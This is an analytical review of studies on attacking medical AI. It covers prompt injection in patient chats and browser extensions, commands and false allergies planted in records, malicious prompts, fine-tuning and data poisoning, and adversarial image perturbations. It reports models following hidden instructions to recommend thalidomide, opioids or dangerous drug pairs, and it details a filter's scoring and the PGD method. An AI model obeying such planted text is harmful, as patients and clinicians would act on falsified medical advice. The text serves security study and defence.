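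Asan Medical Center and Korea JoongAng Daily both reported persistence above 80 percent in all three models, but the article gives 38.9 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. That figure includes conversations where the attack had already failed at the fourth turn. Of the 30 attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Haiku, at most 14 were still working at follow-up, so the model abandoned the bad advice more than half the time. The patient's question may have prompted the change, but the researchers did not test a version without it.

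Ginseng advice persisted most often, in 41 of 45 conversations. Unsafe advice persisted in 11 of 18 conversations about thalidomide or methotrexate, 5 of 9 about meperidine, and 18 of 36 about oxycodone.

In the oxycodone controls, which involved no attack, the models gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice in one of 36 conversations at the main recommendation and in 10 of 36 at follow-up. The attack therefore raised the follow-up rate by about 22 percentage points, to 50%. Something in the longer conversation led the models towards opioids even without an attacker, and a manufacturer that tested only the first recommendation would miss this.

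### Five runs each on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In October 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test on the leading models of the time. They used only the thalidomide scenario and a refined attack that put hidden instructions before the patient's first message. Each conversation then continued to the fourth turn. They ran five conversations per model with the attack and five without.

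A percentage from so few runs can look more precise than it is. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If an attack's true success rate is *p*, the chance of five successes in five independent runs is *p*^5, which is 2.5 percent when *p* is 0.478. The exact method excludes any rate lower than that. For four successes in five runs, the lower limit is the rate at which four or more successes would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would.

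| Model | Unsafe with attack | 95% interval for the true rate | Unsafe without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 48% to 100% | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 (100%) | 48% to 100% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 28% to 99.5% | 0 of 5 |

The "100 percent" for GPT-5 is therefore consistent with an attack that works every time or only about half the time. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overlap almost completely, and the single failed attack is no reason to think Claude Sonnet 4.5 is safer. It would take 36 successes in a row to raise the lower limit above 90 percent. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each reached 36 successes in the main experiment, but those came from 12 scenarios repeated three times, which provide less information than 36 separate scenarios.

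Five runs are enough to show that the attack has an effect. If the hidden text had made no difference to GPT-5, the chance of all five unsafe answers falling in the five attacked conversations would be 1 in 252. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave four unsafe answers, the equivalent chance would be 1 in 42. For a drug as dangerous as thalidomide, even a true rate at the bottom of these intervals would be alarming.

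The intervals measure only the random variation from repeating one scenario with one attack. They don't cover other drugs or other wording, so Lee and colleagues overstate their results when they claim "universal susceptibility across flagship models". They also argue that Claude 3 Haiku's resistance to thalidomide "proved limited" because a later attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that test used a different model and a refined attack, inserted at the start of the conversation instead of at the third turn. They did not test Claude 3 Haiku against the refined attack, which it might also have resisted.

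The models differed in how they used the hidden text. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to it in all four turns, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 first mentioned it in the second or third. In the one failed attack, the latter model began to use the planted content and then corrected itself. A company that stopped its test after the first answer would have recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5 as safe in every run.

### Changing the message before it leaves the patient's device

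The smaller test simulated client-side injection, in which malicious code on the patient's device adds text to her message before it is sent. A browser extension that alters a radiologist's request to the drafter uses the same route. The attack doesn't fit neatly into direct or indirect injection because the instruction arrives in the user's message, but the user didn't write it and is the victim.

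Lee and colleagues built this code for the laboratory, but the browser security company LayerX had already shown something similar on working chatbots. According to LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks*, the box where a user types is usually part of the web page, so a browser extension that can run scripts on the page can read or change the message. LayerX claims that its extension needed no special permissions. The extension opened ChatGPT in a background tab, asked it for information, sent the answers to an outside log and deleted the chat. A similar demonstration on Gemini searched the user's emails and files. Both demonstrations stole data but did not change medical advice.

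LayerX, which sells protection against this kind of attack, also reports that 99 percent of enterprise users have at least one extension installed. That figure counts all extensions, not just malicious ones. Legitimate extensions in Google's store already save and insert prompts for their users, so an extension that edits messages wouldn't look suspicious for that reason alone.

An attacker who can rewrite a patient's question may not need prompt injection. The question and answer appear on the same page, so code that can change one can usually change the other. The attacker could display a recommendation for thalidomide without using the model. Improving the model would not prevent this, because the patient would never see the model's answer.

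Browser makers reason this way. The security FAQ of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, puts extensions installed by malicious software already running on the machine outside its threat model. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, from Microsoft's Edge team, takes a similar view of tampering by other local software. Google decided that the findings LayerX reported to it were not a software vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*. LayerX agreed that the problem didn't need a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. However, *User Profiles* (2025), a study of attackers who can reach a browser's stored files, argues that browsers should now take such attackers into account.

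Injection gives an attacker who already controls the device no new power over what the patient reads, but it may take less work than faking the answers. To fake them, the attacker needs a believable reply to whatever the patient asks, including follow-up questions. With injection, the model writes those replies, and in the smaller test one insertion at the start usually lasted through the conversation. This advantage is shrinking, since an attacker could have another language model write the fake answers.

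An injected answer is harder for the patient to detect than a faked one, but easier for the chatbot company. A faked answer exists only on the patient's screen, so she would find the real one if she opened the same conversation on another device. An injected answer comes from the model, so it looks the same on every device and has the model's usual tone. A faked answer leaves nothing on the company's servers, while an injected message arrives there with the planted text in it, where a filter or an investigator could find it.

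The objection is much weaker when the attacker doesn't need to control the device. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled message, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant with a memory feature may carry that instruction into later conversations. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, some of them in health. Free tools generate the buttons. A link like this can't change the answer on the screen, so its author can use only the injection attack.

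Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and none was trying to make anyone ill. Every ginseng attack in Lee and colleagues' experiment succeeded, and those scenarios are the most similar to Microsoft's cases. Anyone who sells a supplement gains when a chatbot recommends it, whereas probably few people would gain from a stranger taking thalidomide.

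## False statements and commands inside clinical records and documents

An attacker who can write in a medical record, or in a document that a program looks up, can plant a command or a false fact. For example, a line in an old note could instruct the program that drafts chest X-ray reports to report no lesion, or the record could list a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have. Text planted in a chat lasts about as long as the conversation, but in a record it can stay for years and be read again whenever a new doctor has a program summarise the chart.

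### Why a filter for commands misses a false allergy

A filter against prompt injection usually looks for text that resembles an instruction to a model. Liam Kearns built one for *Why Trust Your Agent?*, his June 2026 experiment on software that writes hospital reports. The filter gives each text three scores. The first, *s*, measures how closely the text's meaning matches the nearest of 55 known injection phrases. The second, *a*, measures how far it lies from typical harmless text. The third, *k*, adds points for suspicious keywords. The filter then calculates

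risk = 0.65*s* + 0.35*a* + *k*

with a maximum of 1. It rejects anything that scores 0.70 or more. It lets lower scores through, but logs those from 0.40 upwards as suspicious.

A false note that penicillin gives the patient a rash looks like thousands of harmless notes and unlike any injection phrase. If it scored 0.2 for *s*, 0.1 for *a* and 0 for keywords, its risk would be about 0.17. Kearns could lower the threshold until the filter rejected the note, but the filter would then also reject true notes of penicillin allergies, because a true note and a false one can contain the same words. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the patient or check another record.

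The false allergy isn't an instruction, so it would fool even a model that obeyed only its developer and user, as would the pen marks on pathology slides. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI programs that browse the web. Many of these programs number the items on a page in order, so an attacker who can add content to the page can predict a number, forge it and redirect the program's click. The researchers found the weakness in three products, including Claude in Chrome. In a hospital, a forged patient number or test date might have a similar effect.

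False general claims are easier to catch than false facts about one patient, because software can check a stated maximum dose against a reference work, but reference works don't list an individual patient's allergies.

### An invented test in a patient's story

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested how models handle a false detail without any harmful instruction. They wrote 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians checked, and put one invented detail in each: a laboratory test, a physical or X-ray sign, or a medical condition. Each case had a short and a long version with the same medical content.

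The researchers tested six models on the cases under three conditions: normal settings, an added warning, and a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words instead of varying them. They collected 5,400 answers and counted a "hallucination" whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

On average, the models did so 66 percent of the time without the warning and 44 percent with it. GPT-4o did best, with rates of 53 and 23 percent. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, and the short versions misled the models slightly more often. The abstract's range of 50 to 82 percent "across models and prompting methods" can't include the runs with the warning, because GPT-4o's rate in those runs was 23 percent.

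The warning was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system that ran the study. In the release, one of the researchers says the line cut errors "nearly in half". The average error rate fell by only a third, although GPT-4o's fell by more than half. The result was still promising for such a simple measure, and Mount Sinai has since announced a 2026 study of safety prompts.

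An invented disease is probably easier for a model to flag than a false allergy, because the model can in principle detect that the disease's name was absent from its training data. Penicillin allergies are common, so a warning that something may be wrong doesn't help the model tell a false one from a real one. A hospital would also need to know how often the warning made a model flag a real but rare disease.

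### One false recommendation in a discharge summary

Omar, Sorin and colleagues used real hospital records in their next study, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. HealthManagement.org describes the design in *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each discharge summary taken from MIMIC, a research database of hospital records. The researchers also used 140 health myths from online forums and a set of invented clinical cases. They asked the models to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, and counted a false statement as accepted when a model did not reject it.

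Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives nine models and more than a million prompts. HealthManagement.org gives 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models.

In *Medical False Statements*, an article for the German technology site heise, Dennstädt reports that the models accepted 46.1 percent of the false statements in discharge summaries but only about 8.9 percent of those from Reddit. Across all the material, GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent, while some small models accepted more than 60 percent. The medical model MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) accepted more than 45 percent on average, while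 those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25 percent. The 46.1 percent figure therefore partly reflects how many small models the researchers included, and a product built on a large model might do considerably better.

AI may trust doctors more than social media, as reported in headlines, but the forum myths and discharge summaries also contained different kinds of falsehoods. The forum myths included putting garlic in the rectum, and training data probably includes many warnings about such advice. The false recommendations in the discharge summaries were less outlandish, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus or avoiding citrus before laboratory tests. The invented cases are also evidence against the headline claim, because the models accepted few of the falsehoods in them, although the cases were meant to be realistic and clinically relevant.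 Perhaps a single wrong line is harder to spot in a long, otherwise accurate summary.

A second part of the study gives better evidence because it presented the same falsehoods with different justifications. Adding a claim that many people supported the statement reduced acceptance across all the material from about a third to about an eighth. Adding a claim that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the statement increased acceptance, but this effect is too small to explain the whole gap between discharge summaries and Reddit.

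The researchers asked the models to look for errors. A program that summarises charts normally isn't asked to do this, so it may well repeat false statements more often than these figures suggest. But some of the planted advice was mild, and a busy doctor might have missed it too.

### Commands in record fields and retrieved documents

The Mount Sinai studies used false facts. Kearns's experiment in *Why Trust Your Agent?* is the most detailed test of how commands affect software that reads patient records. He started from an existing application that writes reports on Covid-19 patients and ordinary admissions. The patient records were synthetic, and the chest X-rays came from a public dataset.

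Kearns planted commands in the free-text fields that describe a hospital visit and in the text attached to old X-rays, which the software looked up for comparison. He wrote 20 commands for each place and ran each one once on five models, mostly small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

In the original design, one agent (a model that can operate other programs) had every tool and all the data. Kearns's redesign divided the work among several agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and added the filter described above. He counted an attack as successful if the output moved in the command's intended direction.

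| Attack | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| All commands in free-text fields | 42 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| All commands in retrieved X-ray records | 31 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Commands to change the diagnosis, free-text fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Commands to change the diagnosis, X-ray records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| All other commands (leak data, misuse tools, replace the report) | 26 of 120 | 3 of 120 |

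The redesign nearly eliminated attacks that needed the software to do something outside its job, but the models could still be fooled. In six of the seven tool-misuse attacks that it fixed, the model still tried to use the forbidden tool, and the software blocked the attempt. An attacker who wants a false diagnosis doesn't need a forbidden tool, because writing the diagnosis is part of the agent's job. The redesign also used a separate image classifier to make the software less dependent on the language model's judgement, but this did not protect the diagnosis when the command was in a free-text field.

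The filter performed poorly even against commands, rejecting only two of the 20 in free-text fields. It did not check the retrieved X-ray records, one of which contained a fake system-update notice that earlier results were out of date. This attack succeeded against four of the five models in the original design and two in the redesign.

The original design also reused one conversation for different users' requests, an ordinary programming fault that injection made much worse, because a command in one request could retrieve another patient's report. The redesign started a new conversation for each agent's task, so a command could not retrieve another patient's report this way even if the model obeyed it.

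Kearns wrote both the attacks and the defences himself, and tried each command only once on each model. The almost unchanged rate for false diagnoses through free-text fields comes from six commands, each tried on five models. Other commands might give quite different rates, though restricting tools seems unlikely to protect a diagnosis that the agent is allowed to write.

*MPIB* tested 13 openly available models and found that commands in retrieved documents led to seriously harmful answers less often than commands in the user's message. For the general model Qwen 2.5 72B, the rates were 8 percent for documents and 66 percent for messages. For Meditron 70B, a medically trained model, they were 53 and 94 percent. Less serious failures were common when the commands were in documents. In these cases, Qwen 2.5 32B gave a seriously harmful answer 1.6 percent of the time but an answer of at least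 moderate harm 59 percent of the time.

These percentages are probably too high, because the researchers counted an answer as unsafe whenever the program judging it returned an unreadable verdict, which happened 27 percent of the time. The gap between the channels is also uncertain, because the researchers built the message attacks from medical exam questions and the document attacks from questions about research papers.

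*MPIB* assumed that the model had already retrieved the planted document. Outside a test, an attacker has to get the document retrieved, which can be difficult. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that most attacks on medical retrieval either tailor the planted text to a question the attacker already knows or deal mainly with text and not images. An attacker who writes in a patient's chart may avoid this problem. The X-ray drafter routinely collects the patient's earlier notes, so the planted line doesn't have to compete with other documents.

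### Changing the prompt or the model

An accurate chart can still lead to bad advice if someone has tampered with the software that reads it. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) used 1,200 real discharge notes from MIMIC. They had GPT-4 shorten the notes and kept 200 for testing. They asked language models to say whether each patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine, suggest drugs, and list the tests the patient needed.

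In the first attack, the researchers added a malicious instruction to the software's own prompt, where the user wouldn't see it. The instruction was to advise against the vaccine, recommend ibuprofen together with warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or order unnecessary scans. In the second attack, they fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on answers that contained the same bad advice.

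The table shows how often four of the models recommended the vaccine and the dangerous drug pair.

| Model | Vaccine: normal | Vaccine: malicious prompt | Vaccine: bad training | Drug pair: normal | Drug pair: malicious prompt | Drug pair: bad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 6% | 20% | 1% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% | 81% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5% | 2.5% | 13% | 3% | 86% | 95% |
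| PMC-Llama 13B | 36% | 12% | 2% | 2.5% | 11% | 74% |

For the malicious-prompt columns, the instruction was placed where a developer's instructions belong and the notes were untouched, so the results don't measure how often a command in a patient's note would work. The experiment is closer to a dishonest company selling a medical chatbot with a hidden instruction in it. Yang and colleagues recommend letting users see every prompt, which would help against that company if users read them.

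PMC-Llama, the medically trained model, resisted the malicious prompt best, but the researchers attribute this to its poor ability to follow any instructions. Malicious training changed its answers about as much as it changed the other models' answers.

A buyer could easily miss the bad training, because GPT-4o scored 80.2 percent on a standard set of medical exam questions after training on harmful answers about drugs, and 80.8 percent after training on good ones. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt before the model answered it. This reduced the success of the two attacks on GPT-4o by an average of 33 and 43 percentage points, but reduced it much less on Llama 3.3. Rewriting would be an even weaker defence against a false allergy in a record, since a faithful rewrite would keep it.

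Bad training is one kind of supply-chain attack, which corrupts a model before the device maker receives it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Alber and colleagues put misinformation into 0.001 percent of a model's training data, and harmful answers rose by 4.8 percent while scores on standard tests stayed the same. They also built a check that compares answers with a database of medical facts, and it caught about 92 percent of the harmful ones. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false biomedical facts by directly editing 1.1 percent of a model's weights. Hospital staff could not prevent either attack by guarding their records, because both attacks change the model itself.

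### Who would plant the text

Outside medicine, people have hidden instructions to AI programs in CVs, in court filings, as in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* (2026), and in research manuscripts whose authors wanted a good review. All of these people stood to gain from a favourable judgement.

Some patients could also gain from false statements in their medical documents. Someone who applies for disability benefits, or asks an insurer to pay for an expensive drug, may submit documents that software will read. A patient who wants opioids might benefit from a false record of an allergy to the alternatives. Yang and colleagues suggest that drug companies and healthcare providers might also manipulate models for profit. A clinic that charges for each scan, for example, would earn more if a model recommended more scans.

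None of the studies described here reports a case of someone planting text in a real patient's record to mislead a language model. Kearns invented his records, and the Mount Sinai researchers altered copies of old ones. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because none of these researchers searched a hospital's records for planted text in the way that the pen-mark researchers searched pathology archives for writing on slides.

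Such a search would find commands much more easily than false facts. A hidden command to approve a claim has no innocent explanation, but a false allergy could be a patient's mistake, a clerk's typing error or an entry meant for another patient. A patient can also add a false allergy without using a computer, by reporting it to a nurse.

False allergy entries misled doctors long before language models existed. Language models add a new danger because they may copy a false entry into a summary that a doctor then signs. The chart given to the next model will list the allergy twice, once under a doctor's name.

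## Medical images altered without any text

An attacker can also mislead a model without planting any words, through an adversarial perturbation of the image's pixels.

### Computing the change

To a model, an image is a long list of numbers, *x*. The attacker looks for a list of changes, *d*, that will

maximise *L*(*θ*, *x* + *d*, *y*), with |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*

Here *y* is the true label, such as "collapsed lung", and *θ* is the model's weights, or parameters. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model's answer fits the true label. It is near zero when the model gives the true label almost all the probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Developers train a model by adjusting *θ* to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker leaves *θ* unchanged and adjusts the image to increase it.

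The bound *e* limits how far any pixel can change, so that the alteration stays hard to see. Researchers often write it as a fraction of 255, because ordinary image files number brightness levels from 0 to 255. With *e* = 8/255, no pixel becomes more than 8 levels lighter or darker.

The standard method is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent (PGD) because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has passed the bound back to it, and repeats.

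Such small changes can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a model just multiplied each pixel value by a weight and summed the results. One slightly brighter pixel would hardly move the total, but an attacker can choose all the changes to push it the same way. If an image has 150,000 values that count about equally, coordinated changes move the total nearly 400 times as far as random changes of the same size typically would. Real networks are more complicated, but Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, report that researchers generally blame the parts of a network that behave additively. Ordinary scanner noise is therefore very unlikely to have the same effect, so this kind of perturbation almost always needs an attacker, unlike a pen mark, which can mislead a model by accident.

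The same method works on a model that writes reports. The attacker can compute the loss over the words of the correct answer, or pick a false answer and alter the image to make it more probable.

### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can calculate the gradient directly. An attacker with only black-box access doesn't know the weights, but may compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between chest X-ray models, but describes research on attacks in this area as still fairly limited.

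Transfer to a vision-language model is harder because the perturbation must work in two stages. It must first change the output of the target's vision encoder, which turns an image into numerical features, and those features must then change the words that the language model writes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, compared which parts of a picture mattered most to different models. When they took the most important fifth of the picture for each model, the overlap between two models was only about 10 to 16 percent of the total area the two covered together. A perturbation aimed at the areas that matter to a substitute model can therefore miss those that matter to the target.

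They got better results by concentrating the changes on areas that matched a short description of the picture. On everyday photographs, and without sending the target any trial images, they successfully changed the descriptions 80 percent of the time for GPT-4o, 67 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82 percent for GPT-5.4. Their limit of 8/255 on pixel changes was an average, so pixels in the important areas could change by more. The images were not medical, but the results suggest that newer commercial models are still vulnerable.

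A device maker that adapts a model with public weights makes an attacker's work easier. The attacker would not have the finished product's weights but could use the original model as a close substitute.

### Three image classifiers in 2018

Finlayson and colleagues wanted security researchers to take medicine seriously as a target. They built three classifiers that resembled well-known research systems and did not use a language model. One checked photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, another checked chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, and the third checked close-up photographs of moles for melanoma.

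The black-box attacks used changes computed on a second model with the same architecture but trained separately. Another attack used a visible patch that was computed once and could then be pasted onto any image. The control was a pasted patch cut from a real medical image.

| Accuracy on | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
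| Perturbation, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier chose between two answers, so guessing would have scored far above zero. The control patch shows that covering part of the image explains little of the drop in performance, at least for chest X-rays.

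The black-box results probably overstate what an outside attacker could do, because the attacker may not know the target's architecture. Finlayson and colleagues replied that most medical image classifiers came from the same few public networks, which was a fair point at the time. They also describe the perturbations as imperceptible to people, but they present this as their own impression and report no test with doctors.

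### Attacks on medical vision-language models

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) used PGD on models that answer multiple-choice questions about eight types of medical images, including CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound.

| Model | Correct, unaltered images | Correct, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, a medical model | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model | 78.0% | 59.5% |
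| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained further on medical questions | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained further with perturbed images | 92.8% | 82.3% |

The model that was most accurate on ordinary images did worst under attack, and a manufacturer that compared only ordinary accuracy would have chosen it. The size of the reversal is less certain, because the two models without further training have whole-number scores for every image type, which suggests that the researchers tested them on a smaller sample.

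The last row shows adversarial training, in which developers look for the weights that minimise the average of the largest loss an attacker can cause:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ max over *d* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *d*, *y*) ]

Developers can perturb the training images and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. When Pramana and colleagues did this, their model gave 2.7 fewer correct answers per 100 ordinary images and about 56 more per 100 attacked ones. If every error did equal harm, this training would reduce total harm only when attackers altered more than about 4.5 percent of all images. A hospital is unlikely to face that many, though an insurer dealing with dishonest clinics might. Attackers can also choose the errors that do the most harm, which would lower the threshold. Pramana and colleagues tested only PGD, the attack they had trained the model to resist, so other attacks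 might succeed more often.

Their attack used the gradient of the model's own loss. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tried a transfer attack instead. They used four public vision encoders to compute changes to the image background, left the area of diagnostic interest untouched, and tested 1,000 medical images on six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues had found that changes to the background tend to transfer poorly from one model to another. To overcome this, Ghosh and colleagues also chose changes that drew the substitute model's attention away from the diseased area. A language model then scored how well each wrong answer altered the diagnosis, with 1 meaning complete success. Attacks on Qwen scored 0.74 with the attention step and 0.55 without it. Attacks on Gemini scored 0.48 with a bound of 16/255 on the image changes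 and 0.33 with a bound of 4/255.

These scores are not shares of successful attacks. Ghosh and colleagues also say that their method nearly doubled the best earlier combined score for effect and image quality on GPT-5, from 0.225 to 0.408. But their results list a score of 0.33 for one earlier method, so the improvement was much smaller.

Perturbations can also change what a system retrieves. In *Medusa*, Shang (2025) altered medical images so that the system retrieved misleading text, and reported an average success rate above 90 percent under suitable settings. A drafting tool that searches for similar past cases could therefore go wrong before its language model starts writing.

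### Perturbations compared with hidden text

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, tested both kinds of attack on images of 18 confirmed cancers. They inserted instructions into the request or the image, and separately used substitute models to compute perturbations.

| Model | Success of planted instructions | Success of transferred perturbations |
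|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

Planted instructions worked more often than perturbations on every model, though only slightly more often on MedGemma. However, when the researchers used MedGemma's own weights, perturbations succeeded over 80 percent of the time. Eighteen cases are too few for a reliable ranking. If GPT-5's 44 percent means 8 of 18, its 95 percent confidence interval is about 22 to 69 percent. Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant to instructions, but it may be worse at following them, as PMC-Llama was in the experiment with malicious prompts.

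Perturbing an image takes much more skill than adding hidden text, which anyone with an image editor can do. Finlayson and his colleague Andrew Beam said in The Register's *Beware! Medical AI systems are easy targets for fraud and error* that a perturbation requires some mathematics and knowledge of neural networks, but that someone could package the process in an app for non-experts. Reusable patterns would also make attacks easier. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, one fixed pattern lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on the pathology model CONCH from 95.6 to 78.9 percent.

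Both attacks require a way to alter the image before the model receives it. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hospital's image archive, or PACS, which supplies scans to a breast cancer detection product. They identified known weaknesses in the archive but did not attack the product. They also note that FDA's 2025 draft guidance lists "model evasion" among the risks to AI devices. An attacker with access to the archive could use hidden text without knowing the model's weights, as Clusmann and colleagues showed with the cancer images, but would need the weights or a good substitute to use a perturbation.

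How well either attack survives a hospital's image system depends on how the system processes the file. Lossless compression preserves every pixel and therefore the whole perturbation. Lossy compression discards fine detail, and shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, so some of the changes may cancel out. The nearest evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who added random noise to their altered images or cleaned them with a compression-based program. These defences lowered the attack's score from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision. Attackers can prepare for resizing by computing changes that work across many crops and sizes. Large lettering probably survives processing better than a perturbation does, but faint or tiny letters can disappear, as they did when a skin-cancer program shrank its photographs.

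Radiologists may find a perturbation harder to notice than text, because there are no letters to recognise when they adjust the contrast. Evidence for this is limited. Ghosh and colleagues claim that their images can deceive human experts, but they had three medical interns rate image quality under a senior expert's supervision and did not test whether radiologists would notice the changes. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested five breast radiologists on mammograms that another AI model had altered. The radiologists spotted between 29 and 71 percent of the altered images, which misled the diagnostic software in 69.1 percent of the cases it had originally got right. However, the alterations changed the parts of the image that mattered for diagnosis, so the result may not apply to faint changes spread across every pixel.

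### Swapping the image instead

Someone who can alter a scan could usually replace it with another patient's, so an attacker may not need to compute an adversarial change. Finlayson and colleagues answered this objection with examples from billing and drug trials.

Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if its software classifies a photograph of the mole as malignant. A dishonest clinic could submit photographs of other people's melanomas. The insurer could detect this by searching for duplicates and comparing each photograph with the patient's earlier ones, because images of skin, like retinal images and X-rays, are often as distinctive as fingerprints. But a photograph of the patient's own mole, altered slightly to fool the software, would pass both checks. If the clinic altered only photographs of borderline moles, on which doctors disagree anyway, a human reviewer would have trouble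 proving that the software was wrong.

A drug company might have a similar motive if a regulator let software measure tumours in a trial. It could perturb the scans taken after treatment and still publish them, because the images would show the right patients. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. They add that an insurer could alter images of diabetic eye disease to avoid paying for surgery.

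The motives are believable, but the attack was still hypothetical in 2019. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019) that nobody had yet found such sophisticated attacks in health care. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson conceded that attacks on images were not very realistic at the time, because he could find no insurer or regulator using image software for approvals. He also thought people were unlikely to use such attacks to hurt patients.

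The FAQ also makes the moral argument that people who would never submit a stranger's scan might rotate a photograph or pick the most favourable of several. This is plausible, but it doesn't extend to computed perturbations, which Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues themselves call overt fraud. Someone whose legal or moral concerns stop them from swapping a scan should be just as unwilling to perturb one.

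A perturbation might make the chest X-ray drafter miss a collapsed lung, but the radiologist could still see the collapse on the screen and correct the draft. The perturbation would do harm mainly if the radiologist trusted the draft and looked too quickly. A swapped film, or one edited to remove the disease, could deceive both the model and the radiologist. Software that approves claims without a human reader lacks the check that a radiologist provides.

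Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues propose storing a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, when the scanner captures an image. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so a later comparison would reveal swaps, added text and perturbations. It would not reveal a computed patch stuck to the camera lens, because the patch would already be in the image when the camera made the hash. In the billing example, the clinic that wants the payment also controls the camera, so it could attach such a patch.

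## Clinical products probed by security researchers: Heidi and Doctronic

In early 2026 the security company Mindgard tested two products that doctors and patients were already using: Heidi, which writes clinical notes, and Doctronic, a medical chatbot whose maker also renews prescriptions in Utah. Mindgard sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, as MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) points out, so alarming results are good for its business. Still, neither product's maker denies that its product wrote what Mindgard reported, though both dispute how much it matters.

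### A scribe in New Zealand's emergency departments

Heidi is an AI scribe that drafts a clinical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. Its Australian maker, Heidi Health, said the scribe had cut the average time spent on notes from 17 minutes to 4 in trials (RNZ, 2025). Health New Zealand, the public health service, bought an initial 1,000 licences for emergency departments. By the time Mindgard published its results, 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff were using the scribe.

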